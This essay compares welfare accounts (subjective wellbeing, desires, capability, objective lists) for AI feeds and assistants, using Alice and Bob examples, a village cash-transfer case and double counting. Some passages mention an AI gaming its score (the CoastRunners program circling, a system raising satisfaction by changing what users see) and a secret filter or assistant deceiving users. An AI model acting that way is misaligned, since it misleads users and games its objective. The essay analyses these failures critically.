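When a service hides one sign of success, people may turn to another. If Alice can't see Bob's salary, she can judge it from his car, and if she can't see his like count, she can read the comments. The points experiment suggests that people don't need a very meaningful measure to compare themselves with others. Some replacements could be worse than the sign that was hidden. Bob might spend his pay rise on a boat partly because nobody can see his payslip, which would cost him money and still upset Alice.

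Governments can choose a policy between complete secrecy and complete openness. Norway kept its tax records searchable but in 2014 started telling taxpayers who had looked them up. Someone with a good reason to check a record can still do so, but Alice may hesitate to look up Bob if he will find out. Perez-Truglia told the American Economic Association that information can be disclosed in "a million ways", and that we should look for those that keep the benefits and avoid most of the harm.

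### A feed hides Bob's new house

Suppose Alice's friend Bob buys a house across town and posts twenty photographs of it in a month. The algorithm that runs Alice's feed predicts that the photographs will make her feel worse, so it hides them all. Nobody has told her that it does this.

On a subjective-wellbeing account, the feed should hide the photographs if doing so makes people feel better overall. The answer depends heavily on whether Alice finds out. Let c be what she would lose from seeing them, d the extra loss if she learns that the feed kept the house from her, and p the chance that she learns about both. Hiding is better for her if

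p(c + d) < c

If c is 0.10 points and d is 0.15, p has to be below 0.4. Bob will probably invite her to see the house, or a mutual friend will mention it, so p is likely higher than that. If the house belonged to a stranger in another country, p would be close to zero, and she would hardly care that the feed had left it out.

Bob's wellbeing also counts on this account. He may have hoped that Alice would be pleased for him, and he could easily take her silence for coldness. How much to hide might also depend on which kind of subjective wellbeing matters. If Alice's welfare consists in her feelings from moment to moment, hiding nineteen of the twenty photographs from her could prevent nineteen bad moments, but if it consists in her satisfaction with her life, seeing one photograph might do as much damage as seeing all twenty.

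On a capability account, there is no comparable reason for the feed to hide anything. Alice can do and be everything she could before Bob bought the house, so she has lost no functioning that a filter could restore. If she had lost something, for example because buyers like Bob had made housing in her area unaffordable, hiding his house would not help her buy one, and it would make her less aware of why she couldn't.

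She might also need some of the information in the posts. Bob might mention a loan scheme she could use, or explain that he is moving too far away to drive her to work. A single missing post is unlikely to matter much. But a feed that regularly removes news of other people's houses, jobs and courses could leave her with a poor idea of what is possible for someone like her, and unable to choose options she has never heard of.

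On an objective-list account that includes pleasure, sparing Alice some unhappy evenings may count in favour of hiding. If the list also includes knowledge of important matters, hiding may leave her worse off in that respect. The colour of Bob's kitchen tiles doesn't seem important, but it is harder to say that of a major event in a friend's life.

Friendship probably matters most here. Friends normally know about each other's good news and sometimes have to get over a little envy. If Alice never learns about the house, she can't congratulate Bob, help him move or tell him that she finds his luck hard to take. Their friendship may become shallower even if neither of them ever knows why. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about AI companions in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They argue that AI systems should protect people's wish to keep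 their bonds with other humans, as well as their wellbeing in the moment.

The three accounts come closest to agreeing when the feed shows Alice one post saying Bob has moved house and leaves out the other nineteen unless she asks for them. She knows about the move and can congratulate him, but avoids most of the repeated exposure. The accounts also largely agree about strangers. If Alice would feel better without seeing pictures of celebrities' houses, she loses no friendship and very little useful information when the feed leaves them out.

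The accounts disagree when Alice would never find out that Bob's house was being hidden from her and Bob would never mind. Under a subjective-wellbeing account, there is then nothing wrong with hiding it for the rest of her life. Capability and objective-list accounts can still count what she was unable to learn or share.

### Secret filters, defaults and settings

A defender of secret filtering can argue that no feed shows everything. If Alice follows 300 people, the platform has to choose which posts to show first, and leaving out a post that would hurt her seems no more dishonest than leaving out a boring one. Telling her could also defeat the purpose, because a notice such as "We have hidden a post that may make you envious" would probably make her look for it.

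If Alice believes that the feed shows her friends' important news, she will take Bob's absence as a sign that nothing much has happened to him. The company would then be maintaining a false belief to control how she feels, which is deceptive even if it never states anything untrue. Leaving out a dull post doesn't raise the same problem, because she would expect that and wouldn't mind learning about it.

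Secrecy also takes away her chance to object. She might prefer to feel envious for a week and know what is happening to her friends. Many people apparently have the same preference about pay. Some employees at the bank were willing to give up days or even weeks of salary to learn what their managers or peers earned. They may have been wrong about what would make them happy, but they didn't want someone else to decide that they were better off not knowing.

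Human tact differs here because people choose what to share about their own lives. If Bob knows that Alice has just lost her job, he may not mention the house for a while, and she can ask him about it or complain later. Bob also has an interest in making that choice himself. At the bank, 80% of employees would give up a cash reward to stop their employer from telling co-workers what they earned. If a company filters Bob's posts about the house without telling either of them, it overrides both his decision to share the news and her wish to hear it.

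A disclosed default is easier to defend. The company could hide like counts or repeated posts about purchases for everyone, say so plainly when people first open the app, and let them change the setting. This would help people who never look at their settings, including those who are too unhappy or too young to think of changing them. It would also spare teenagers from having to be the first in their class to hide their likes, which many would find hard.

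But people often skip notices, and a sentence buried in the terms of service would leave Alice no better informed than a secret filter. A default also affects people who would rather see everything. The Wire reports that Instagram made hiding counts optional, saying that some people benefited from it and others found it annoying. The reason is fair, but it also suited a company whose tests had shown that hiding counts could cost it money. A company with the opposite incentive might call something a wellbeing feature because it kept people scrolling.

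A setting that Alice chooses respects her autonomy best. She could set her feed to hide posts about house purchases for three months, just as she might ask a friend not to talk about money at dinner. She would know why the posts were missing, so the feed wouldn't be deceiving her. A time limit would help, because people who avoid every painful comparison might miss something useful or find the next one harder to bear. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a conflict between a person's immediate and long-term wellbeing, and point out that people's preferences may change as they use an AI system. If the system learns Alice's preferences only from her reactions to a feed it has already filtered, it can't easily distinguish whether she has lost interest in Bob or has just stopped hearing about him.

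However, the people who would benefit most may never use the setting. Hiding like counts by default seems reasonable, especially for teenagers, if the default is well explained, because little information is lost. The company should let Alice choose whether to see a friend's major news. Pay needs a different arrangement, because a setting that spared her an unpleasant comparison could also hide discrimination from her.

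Secrecy is harder to justify in an assistant than in a feed. Kirk and colleagues note that most people don't feel they have a relationship with a recommendation algorithm, but they may come to feel that way about an assistant that talks to them, remembers what they say and acts for them. Alice would then be more likely to rely on what it tells her. If she asks for five interesting things from the day's messages, it can leave out Bob's promotion without misleading her. If she asks whether there is any news from Bob and it says no, it has lied. If she has asked it to keep promotions from her, it can remind her and ask whether she wants to hear the news now.

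## Choosing an account for an AI system

Developers of the feed that might hide Bob's house, or the assistant that might leave out his promotion, have to decide what the system should count as good for Alice. A true account of welfare could still work badly as an instruction to a machine, for example because nobody can measure what matters under that account.

### Five tests

One test is whether the system can get the data. Alice's assistant sees what she types and perhaps her calendar, but it can't see her lying awake. Another is whether the system could raise the score without helping her. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a program that learned to score highly in the game CoastRunners by going round in circles without ever finishing the race.

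A system should also respect Alice's own view of her life, which may depend more on her garden than her income. It should be fair about other people's gains, without treating everything good that happens to Bob as harm to her or overlooking the clinic that stopped answering its telephone. She should be able to find out why the system reached its verdict, and to challenge it.

Subjective wellbeing is easier to measure for groups than for one person, since governments already collect life-satisfaction scores. The effect of a neighbour's gain on one person's score may be so small that a study needs thousands of people to detect it, so an assistant that puts Alice's loss at 0.1 points is guessing.

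The score is also easy to raise. Suppose b₁ is 0.4 and b₂ is 0.6 in the standard equation, and Alice compares herself with people who earn 60,000. If her feed shows her mostly people on 30,000, and she starts comparing herself with them instead, her life satisfaction rises by 0.6 × ln(2), or 0.42 points. A system would have to raise her pay by 52% to achieve the same increase. Defenders of the account can't call this a trick if she really is more satisfied. They can object only when the score rises and her satisfaction doesn't, as when an assistant asks her to rate her life just after some good news. A system that maximises Alice's life-satisfaction score may override her wish to know how her friends are, even though the score records her own judgement. The score also counts her envy in full, and she would find it hard to dispute a prediction about how she will feel next month.

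A desire-based system has plenty of data, because Alice makes choices all day. But as Gabriel notes, many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, which is also why Russell's machine couldn't distinguish envy from a lack of care. The system could raise its score by changing what she wants. It respects her view of her life if it asks her what she wants and doesn't just count her clicks. It needs an extra rule to deal with spite. She can correct it easily if it shows her which wishes it has inferred.

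Much of the data for a capability account consists of facts about the world, such as what a phone costs and how far Dana can walk. An AI system could inflate its measure of welfare by adding options that nobody can use, or many nearly identical phone contracts, but not by hiding Bob's boat from Alice. Somebody has to choose the list of capabilities, but Alice then decides what to do with her options, and Bob's gain counts against her only if it removes one of them. The system's verdicts are also easy to check. For example, Dana can test a report that she can see a doctor by trying to book an appointment.

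An objective-list account is the hardest to supply with data. An assistant can count Alice's messages to Bob, but old friends may write rarely, and a system that rewards messages could increase their number without making the two closer. An assistant using the list may also promote things Alice doesn't care about, unless the account is a hybrid that requires her engagement. The account treats Bob's gains sensibly. Its reasons are easy to explain, but Alice usually can't check the weights.

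| | Subjective wellbeing | Desires | Capability | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Good for groups, poor for one person | Plentiful but ambiguous | Mostly observable | Poor for friendship |
| Raising the score without helping | Easy | Possible, by changing what she wants | Possible, with useless options | Easy if it relies on crude measures |
| Her own view | Counts her verdict, may ignore her values | Good if the system asks her | Good once someone has set the list | Poor, better for a hybrid |
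| Others' gains | Counts all envy | Needs a rule about spite | Counts only lost abilities | Counts only lost goods |
| Explaining and contesting | Hard to dispute a forecast | Easy for stated wishes | Easy to check | Clear reasons, disputed weights |

No account passes every test. The capability account does best where a system decides for many people who can't question it individually. But under that account, a teenager whose feed makes her miserable has lost little if she can still do everything she could before.

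### What researchers have proposed

Developers have mostly tried to align AI systems with people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this approach assumes preferences are fixed, complete and independent of context and of other people. The assumption fails for Alice, who was happier with 40,000 before Bob earned 60,000. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to adding up everyone's preferences, because the total may not track welfare or what is morally acceptable.

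Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an assistant to the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people with a stake in it. Those standards could forbid it to help Alice sabotage Bob. They wouldn't by themselves determine whether Alice has lost anything, so the people negotiating them would have to decide that or agree to leave it open.

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish a system that serves its operator's goals from one that also takes account of the other people it affects. If an assistant helps Bob negotiate his rise, Alice is one of those people. The distinction gives a developer reason to look for effects on her, but the developer still needs an account of welfare to decide whether her envy is a harm or only a reaction.

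Gabriel compared six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, wellbeing, or values. He thought wellbeing had much in its favor, and took it to include health, education, relationships and a sense of self-worth. He thought people disagree less about these goods than about what it is rational to want. He also cited Sen's and Nussbaum's work on capabilities.

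But he found wellbeing incomplete as a target, because it doesn't settle how to trade one person's interests against another's, and because stealing could be in someone's interest and still be wrong. He concluded that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept. He also warns that some people want to see others fail, and that a machine serving every preference would serve theirs. This warning addresses spite, but leaves open whether Bob's gain lowers Alice's wellbeing when she wishes him no harm.

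A formal model of AI assistance comes closer to comparison. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build on Sen and write what a person manages to do and be as

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for her resources, c for her own characteristics, such as her eyesight, and s for the conditions of her society. The function f is the way she uses what she has. Social norms belong in s. If employers expect certain clothes, a person may need to be able to afford them to keep a job. Adam Smith's example of the linen shirt fits the formula. The clinic's move to online booking changes s but not Dana's x or c.

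London and Heidari then set a minimum for each basic capability. The minimum depends on c but not on s or x, which fits Sen's view that needs are absolute. An action is seriously wrong if it takes away a person's last way of reaching all her minimums at once. By this standard the clinic wrongs Dana but not Alice. Bob's boat could count as a wrong to Alice only if it changed how people treat her, or hurt her so badly that she fell below the minimum for emotional life, a capability on the list London and Heidari borrow from Nussbaum. They don't intend anyone to automate the model, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if someone tries.

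*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that a machine calculate its target. The system estimates a person's chance of reaching each of many goals they might have, without trying to learn which ones they want. It gives extra weight to reliable chances and adds up the results, so someone who could reach any one of four goals with certainty scores 4. In its simplest form, the system then tries to minimize the sum of 1/score across people.

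If Alice and Bob both score 4, the sum is 0.5. If Bob rises to 8 and Alice stays at 4, the sum falls to 0.375, and the system treats the change purely as an improvement. If Bob rises to 5 by taking an option from Alice, who drops to 3, the sum rises to 0.53, and the system treats the change as a loss. Bob would have to reach 6 to make up for the one option she lost. The measure therefore counts competition for places and participation costs, but not felt comparison. It also makes no exception for hostile goals, since a goal can be almost any state of affairs, including one in which Bob has no boat.

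Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. They suggest a penalty to discourage this, since a target based on what people can do does not by itself prevent deception. Their only experiment used one simulated human in a small grid. In all five runs, the system fetched a key, unlocked a door and got out of the way without information about where the human wanted to go. This is encouraging, but an experiment with only one human cannot test the effects of comparison with others.

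The most recent proposal, *Positive Alignment* (2026), does not choose a single account. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They describe four families of theory: pleasure and satisfaction, desire, objective lists, and the development of human excellence. Capability is not a separate family. They would draw on all four and let users and communities decide what a system should promote. They would also avoid using any single measure, such as happiness, because it could distort the lives it was meant to improve.

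Laukkonen and colleagues also recognise that a person's flourishing is hard to separate from that of her family and society. But the four families of accounts disagree about how to count Alice's reaction to Bob, so a system that draws on all of them still needs to weight them. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that when values really conflict, designing an AI means choosing between them.

### What developers' rules say about wellbeing

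OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Neither happiness nor life satisfaction is one of the five. Under the rule on agency, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. This is closest to a desire-based account, with some of the capability account's emphasis on freedom.

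Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from the document that closely resembles Alice's situation. A model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, but it must show her those assumptions and let her correct them. An assistant that assumed, without telling her, that Alice would be unhappy among richer colleagues would break this rule.

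The document also treats it as paternalism for a model to secretly decide what a user really wants. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask one simple question and place the order if he confirms. If Alice has asked not to hear about promotions, an assistant could treat her request in the same way.

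These examples are fairly easy. It would be harder to say what the model should do if Alice had never asked for protection and Bob's news would hurt her badly. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi makes this criticism of the new version in general. He thinks several principles support the same answer in many of its examples, so they teach little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed instructions to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the document, so the rules are evidence of what it intends, not of what its systems do.

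Wellbeing counts for more when users are aged 13 to 17. Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness* reports that OpenAI put their safety above all its other goals, including helpfulness and user freedom. Models should also encourage them to rely on trusted adults and offline relationships. CIOL's *ChatGPT Updates Model Rules to Strengthen Teen Safety Online* lists body image and disordered eating among the subjects that need extra care. Body image is the closest of these to comparison, since teenagers often judge their bodies against other people's. But the rule concerns a danger to health and wouldn't apply to a teenager who minds that her friend has a nicer house.

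In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. Laukkonen and colleagues say it relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions, and describes qualities the models should have, such as honesty and care. They think developers still need to say which dimensions of wellbeing a model should support, and how it should balance conflicting ideas of a good life.

### Advising Alice after Bob's rise

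Suppose Alice and Bob work for the same firm. Alice tells her AI assistant that Bob's pay rise has been bothering her, and that another firm has offered her a job paying 50,000. Most people at that firm earn 90,000, while her current colleagues earn about 45,000. She asks whether to take the job.

A system that maximises Alice's life satisfaction might use the standard equation, with her colleagues as the reference group. With b₁ at 0.4 and b₂ at 0.6, she gains ln(1.25), or 0.22 points, from her own higher pay and loses 0.6 × ln(2), or 0.42 points, because her colleagues' average pay doubles. The system advises her to refuse. If b₂ were below about 0.19, it would advise her to accept. No assistant knows one person's b₂ that precisely, and Alice might even find her new colleagues' pay encouraging if she expected to reach it.

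On a capability account, the extra 10,000 lets her do more, unless the job takes away something else. She might need 3,000 a year for the clothes and lunches that people at the new firm expect, which leaves 7,000. If the longer commute means she can't collect her child from school, the assistant should consider that loss along with the money. London and Heidari judge a person's options by her considered life plan, which can have several dimensions with no exchange rate between them. If the new job is better for her career and worse for her family life, neither choice is better overall, and the decision is hers.

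An objective-list theorist would ask about the work itself and about the friends she would leave behind. A desire-based assistant would ask what she wants from a job. If she said she wanted to earn more than Bob, the assistant would have to consider whether the wish was about him or about her own position.

Despite these differences, the accounts would support much the same conversation. The assistant should ask why Bob's rise bothers her. If he does the same work and got the rise by playing golf with the manager, she has reason to ask for equal pay, and getting it would probably make her more satisfied, give her more options and remove an injustice. If the firm has passed her over, the offer looks better on every account. The assistant should also tell her that she would be among the lowest-paid people at the new firm and that some people mind this, since she can judge better than the assistant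 whether it would bother her.

The accounts diverge if Bob earned the pay rise and Alice has lost nothing except her peace of mind. A system that maximises satisfaction has a reason to steer her towards poorer colleagues and away from news of Bob, even if she would learn less at work and see less of a friend. An assistant that counted only capabilities would have no reason to help her feel better, because she has lost none. That seems wrong too, because she came to it unhappy. A good assistant could offer to talk through the envy or suggest muting Bob's posts for a while, and let her choose.

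### Evaluating a cash transfer to half a village

Suppose a charity uses an AI system to compare two programmes with the same cost in a village of 100 equally poor households. One programme gives 1,000 dollars each to 50 households chosen by lottery, and the other installs a water pump for everyone.

In this invented example, the cash raises life satisfaction by 0.4 points in each recipient household and lowers it by 0.2 points in each non-recipient household. The total gain is 20 points and the total loss is 10. Of the points lost, 9 are due to people minding their neighbours' luck and 1 is due to higher prices. The cash also lets 20 recipient households afford a basic set of functionings for the first time, while the higher prices push 3 other households below that level. The pump raises satisfaction by 0.12 points in every household and brings 8 households up to the basic level.

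| What the system counts | Cash for half the village | Water pump |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's life satisfaction | +10 points | +12 points |
| Life satisfaction, leaving out losses from minding | +19 points | +12 points |
| Households that can afford the basic set | +17 | +8 |

The choice of account therefore decides which programme the system recommends. A system that counts all satisfaction recommends the pump, while one that leaves out resentment or counts capabilities recommends the cash. An objective-list system would need to know whether children learned more and whether friendships survived the lottery, and it couldn't give a total without weights. The households that lost the lottery wanted the money, but they wouldn't have had it without the programme either, so on a desire-based account only a wish that their neighbours should go without would count against the transfer.

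The accounts agree much more about how to improve the cash programme. The charity could work in half as many villages and pay every household there 1,000 dollars. Across two villages, the original plan produces 20 points of satisfaction and brings 34 more households to the basic level. Under the new plan, one of the two villages gets all the money. If each of the 100 paid households gains only 0.3 points, because nobody gets ahead of a neighbour, the total is still 30 points. 40 households reach the basic level if the share of recipients who do so stays the same and the extra spending in one place doesn't raise prices further.

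Paying every household in both villages 500 dollars would also reduce resentment, but it could make the accounts disagree again. If each household needs a roof that costs 800 dollars, 500 may leave all of them without one. The system should therefore report how many people lose an ability, how many lose satisfaction, and why, before it combines these losses into a total. A charity that saw only "+10" and "+12" wouldn't know that its choice depended on how much the neighbours' resentment should count.

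### Combining accounts without counting a harm twice

A developer who isn't sure which account is right can score the whole outcome under each one, then weight the scores by their confidence in each account. Suppose Dana can't see a doctor for a year because the clinic takes bookings only online. Her life satisfaction falls by 0.30 points, of which 0.25 comes from the missing doctor and 0.05 from minding that her neighbours have smartphones. Officials also ask people how bad it would be to lose access to a doctor for a year, including the worry it would cause. They say it would be as bad as losing 0.50 points of satisfaction, and the officials use this figure as the capability score.

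If the officials have 40% confidence in a subjective-wellbeing account and 60% in a capability account, Dana's expected loss is

0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.42

The result lies between the two scores, as it should. She has lost 0.30 if satisfaction is what matters and 0.50 if capability is.

The tempting mistake is to add 0.30 and 0.50 and report a loss of 0.80. That treats the missing doctor and the unhappiness it caused as two separate harms. On a subjective-wellbeing account the doctor matters because of how Dana feels without one, and on a capability account her unhappiness is mainly a sign of what she can't do. (GiveWell avoided a similar mistake when it declined to add neighbours' lost consumption to their lost satisfaction.)

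Someone could reasonably hold that being able to see a doctor and feeling content are both good in themselves. The officials would then add both into one total, but they would have to count the overlap only once. People included the usual worry when they put the loss at 0.50, so that figure already contains the 0.25 points of distress over the missing doctor. Only the 0.05 from minding the smartphones is new, so the total loss is 0.55.

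The mistake can change a decision. Suppose 100 patients are in Dana's position, and reopening the telephone line costs as much as another project that would produce 65 points.

| Method | Loss per patient | Loss for 100 patients | Reopen the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction only | 0.30 | 30 | No |
| Capability only | 0.50 | 50 | No |
| Weighted by confidence | 0.42 | 42 | No |
| Both goods, overlap removed | 0.55 | 55 | No |
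| Both scores added | 0.80 | 80 | Yes |

Only the method that counts Dana's distress twice favours the telephone line. A system that uses many indicators is especially likely to double-count, because income, access to services, mood and satisfaction all fall when one thing goes wrong. Before adding two losses, its developers should ask whether repairing one would remove the other. If Dana could book by telephone again, 0.25 of her lost satisfaction would come back, while the 0.05 would remain.

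Weighting by confidence is also problematic because capability has no natural unit. If the officials had valued access to a doctor at 1.00 instead of 0.50, the weighted loss would be 0.72 per patient, and the weighting would favor the telephone line. The choice of unit can matter as much as confidence in the accounts. It is safer to vary the unit and see whether the recommendation changes, or to look for an option that does well on each account separately, such as paying every household in fewer villages.

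Averaging is also the wrong way to handle moral limits on which losses count. If Bob's boat lowers Alice's satisfaction by 0.10 points and doesn't affect her capabilities, the weighted loss is 0.04, so her envy still counts at 40%. Someone who agrees with Harsanyi that envy should not count morally would give it no weight. Harsanyi's rule isn't a rival theory of welfare to be averaged with the others, so a developer who accepts it should apply it before averaging.

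### One account or several

The best argument for using a single account is that people can understand it and hold the developer to it. For a public system that affects many people, capability seems the strongest candidate. Under it, Dana's problem with the clinic counts, Bob can enjoy his boat, and a company gets no credit for hiding inequality. Officials can publish the list of capabilities, and anyone who can't do something on it can say so.

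The main objection is that people can be wretched with all their capabilities intact. A system that measured only capabilities would see no loss for the Malawian girls who missed out on cash and became more anxious, unless their distress stopped them doing something. Adding freedom from distress to the list of capabilities would help, but felt comparisons would then count again. Heitzig and Potham also point out that the list is hard to compile.

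Subjective wellbeing is the other account that could seriously be considered for use alone. It needs no list of goods or capabilities, it counts distress whatever the source, and it measures every loss in one unit. Its defenders can fairly say that the other accounts let officials or engineers overrule people about their own lives. But for a system that pursues a higher wellbeing score, changing what people see is often easier than changing how they live. A tax office that uses satisfaction data has limited power to change what people see, whereas a social media feed does so constantly.

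A system can combine the accounts by using each for a different purpose. It would first rule out options that push anyone below a basic level of capability. Among the remaining options, an assistant would follow Alice's own stated priorities, in the spirit of Haybron and Tiberius's proposal, and leave her free to revise them. Satisfaction and mood would be warning signs, not targets. If the 80 underpaid employees suddenly became less satisfied, the system would tell the firm to look at its pay, and making them feel better about their pay would not count as success. This also avoids most double counting, because the system never adds a satisfaction score to a capability score.

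Critics can object that a mixture gives developers too much discretion. A company that wanted to hide Bob's house could appeal to Alice's mood one day and to her freedom the next. The order of the steps also favours capability, so someone who thinks welfare consists in happiness will see the mixture as a capability account with a few concessions. Few people would accept strict priority if keeping one household just above the basic level meant a year of misery for a hundred others.

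Publishing the steps in advance would limit the first problem. Allowing exceptions for very large losses of wellbeing would ease the last, though someone would have to decide how large a loss must be to qualify. The warning signs also need protection, because if managers earn bonuses when fewer warnings appear, satisfaction becomes a target again, and the easiest way to meet it is to hide Bob's boat.
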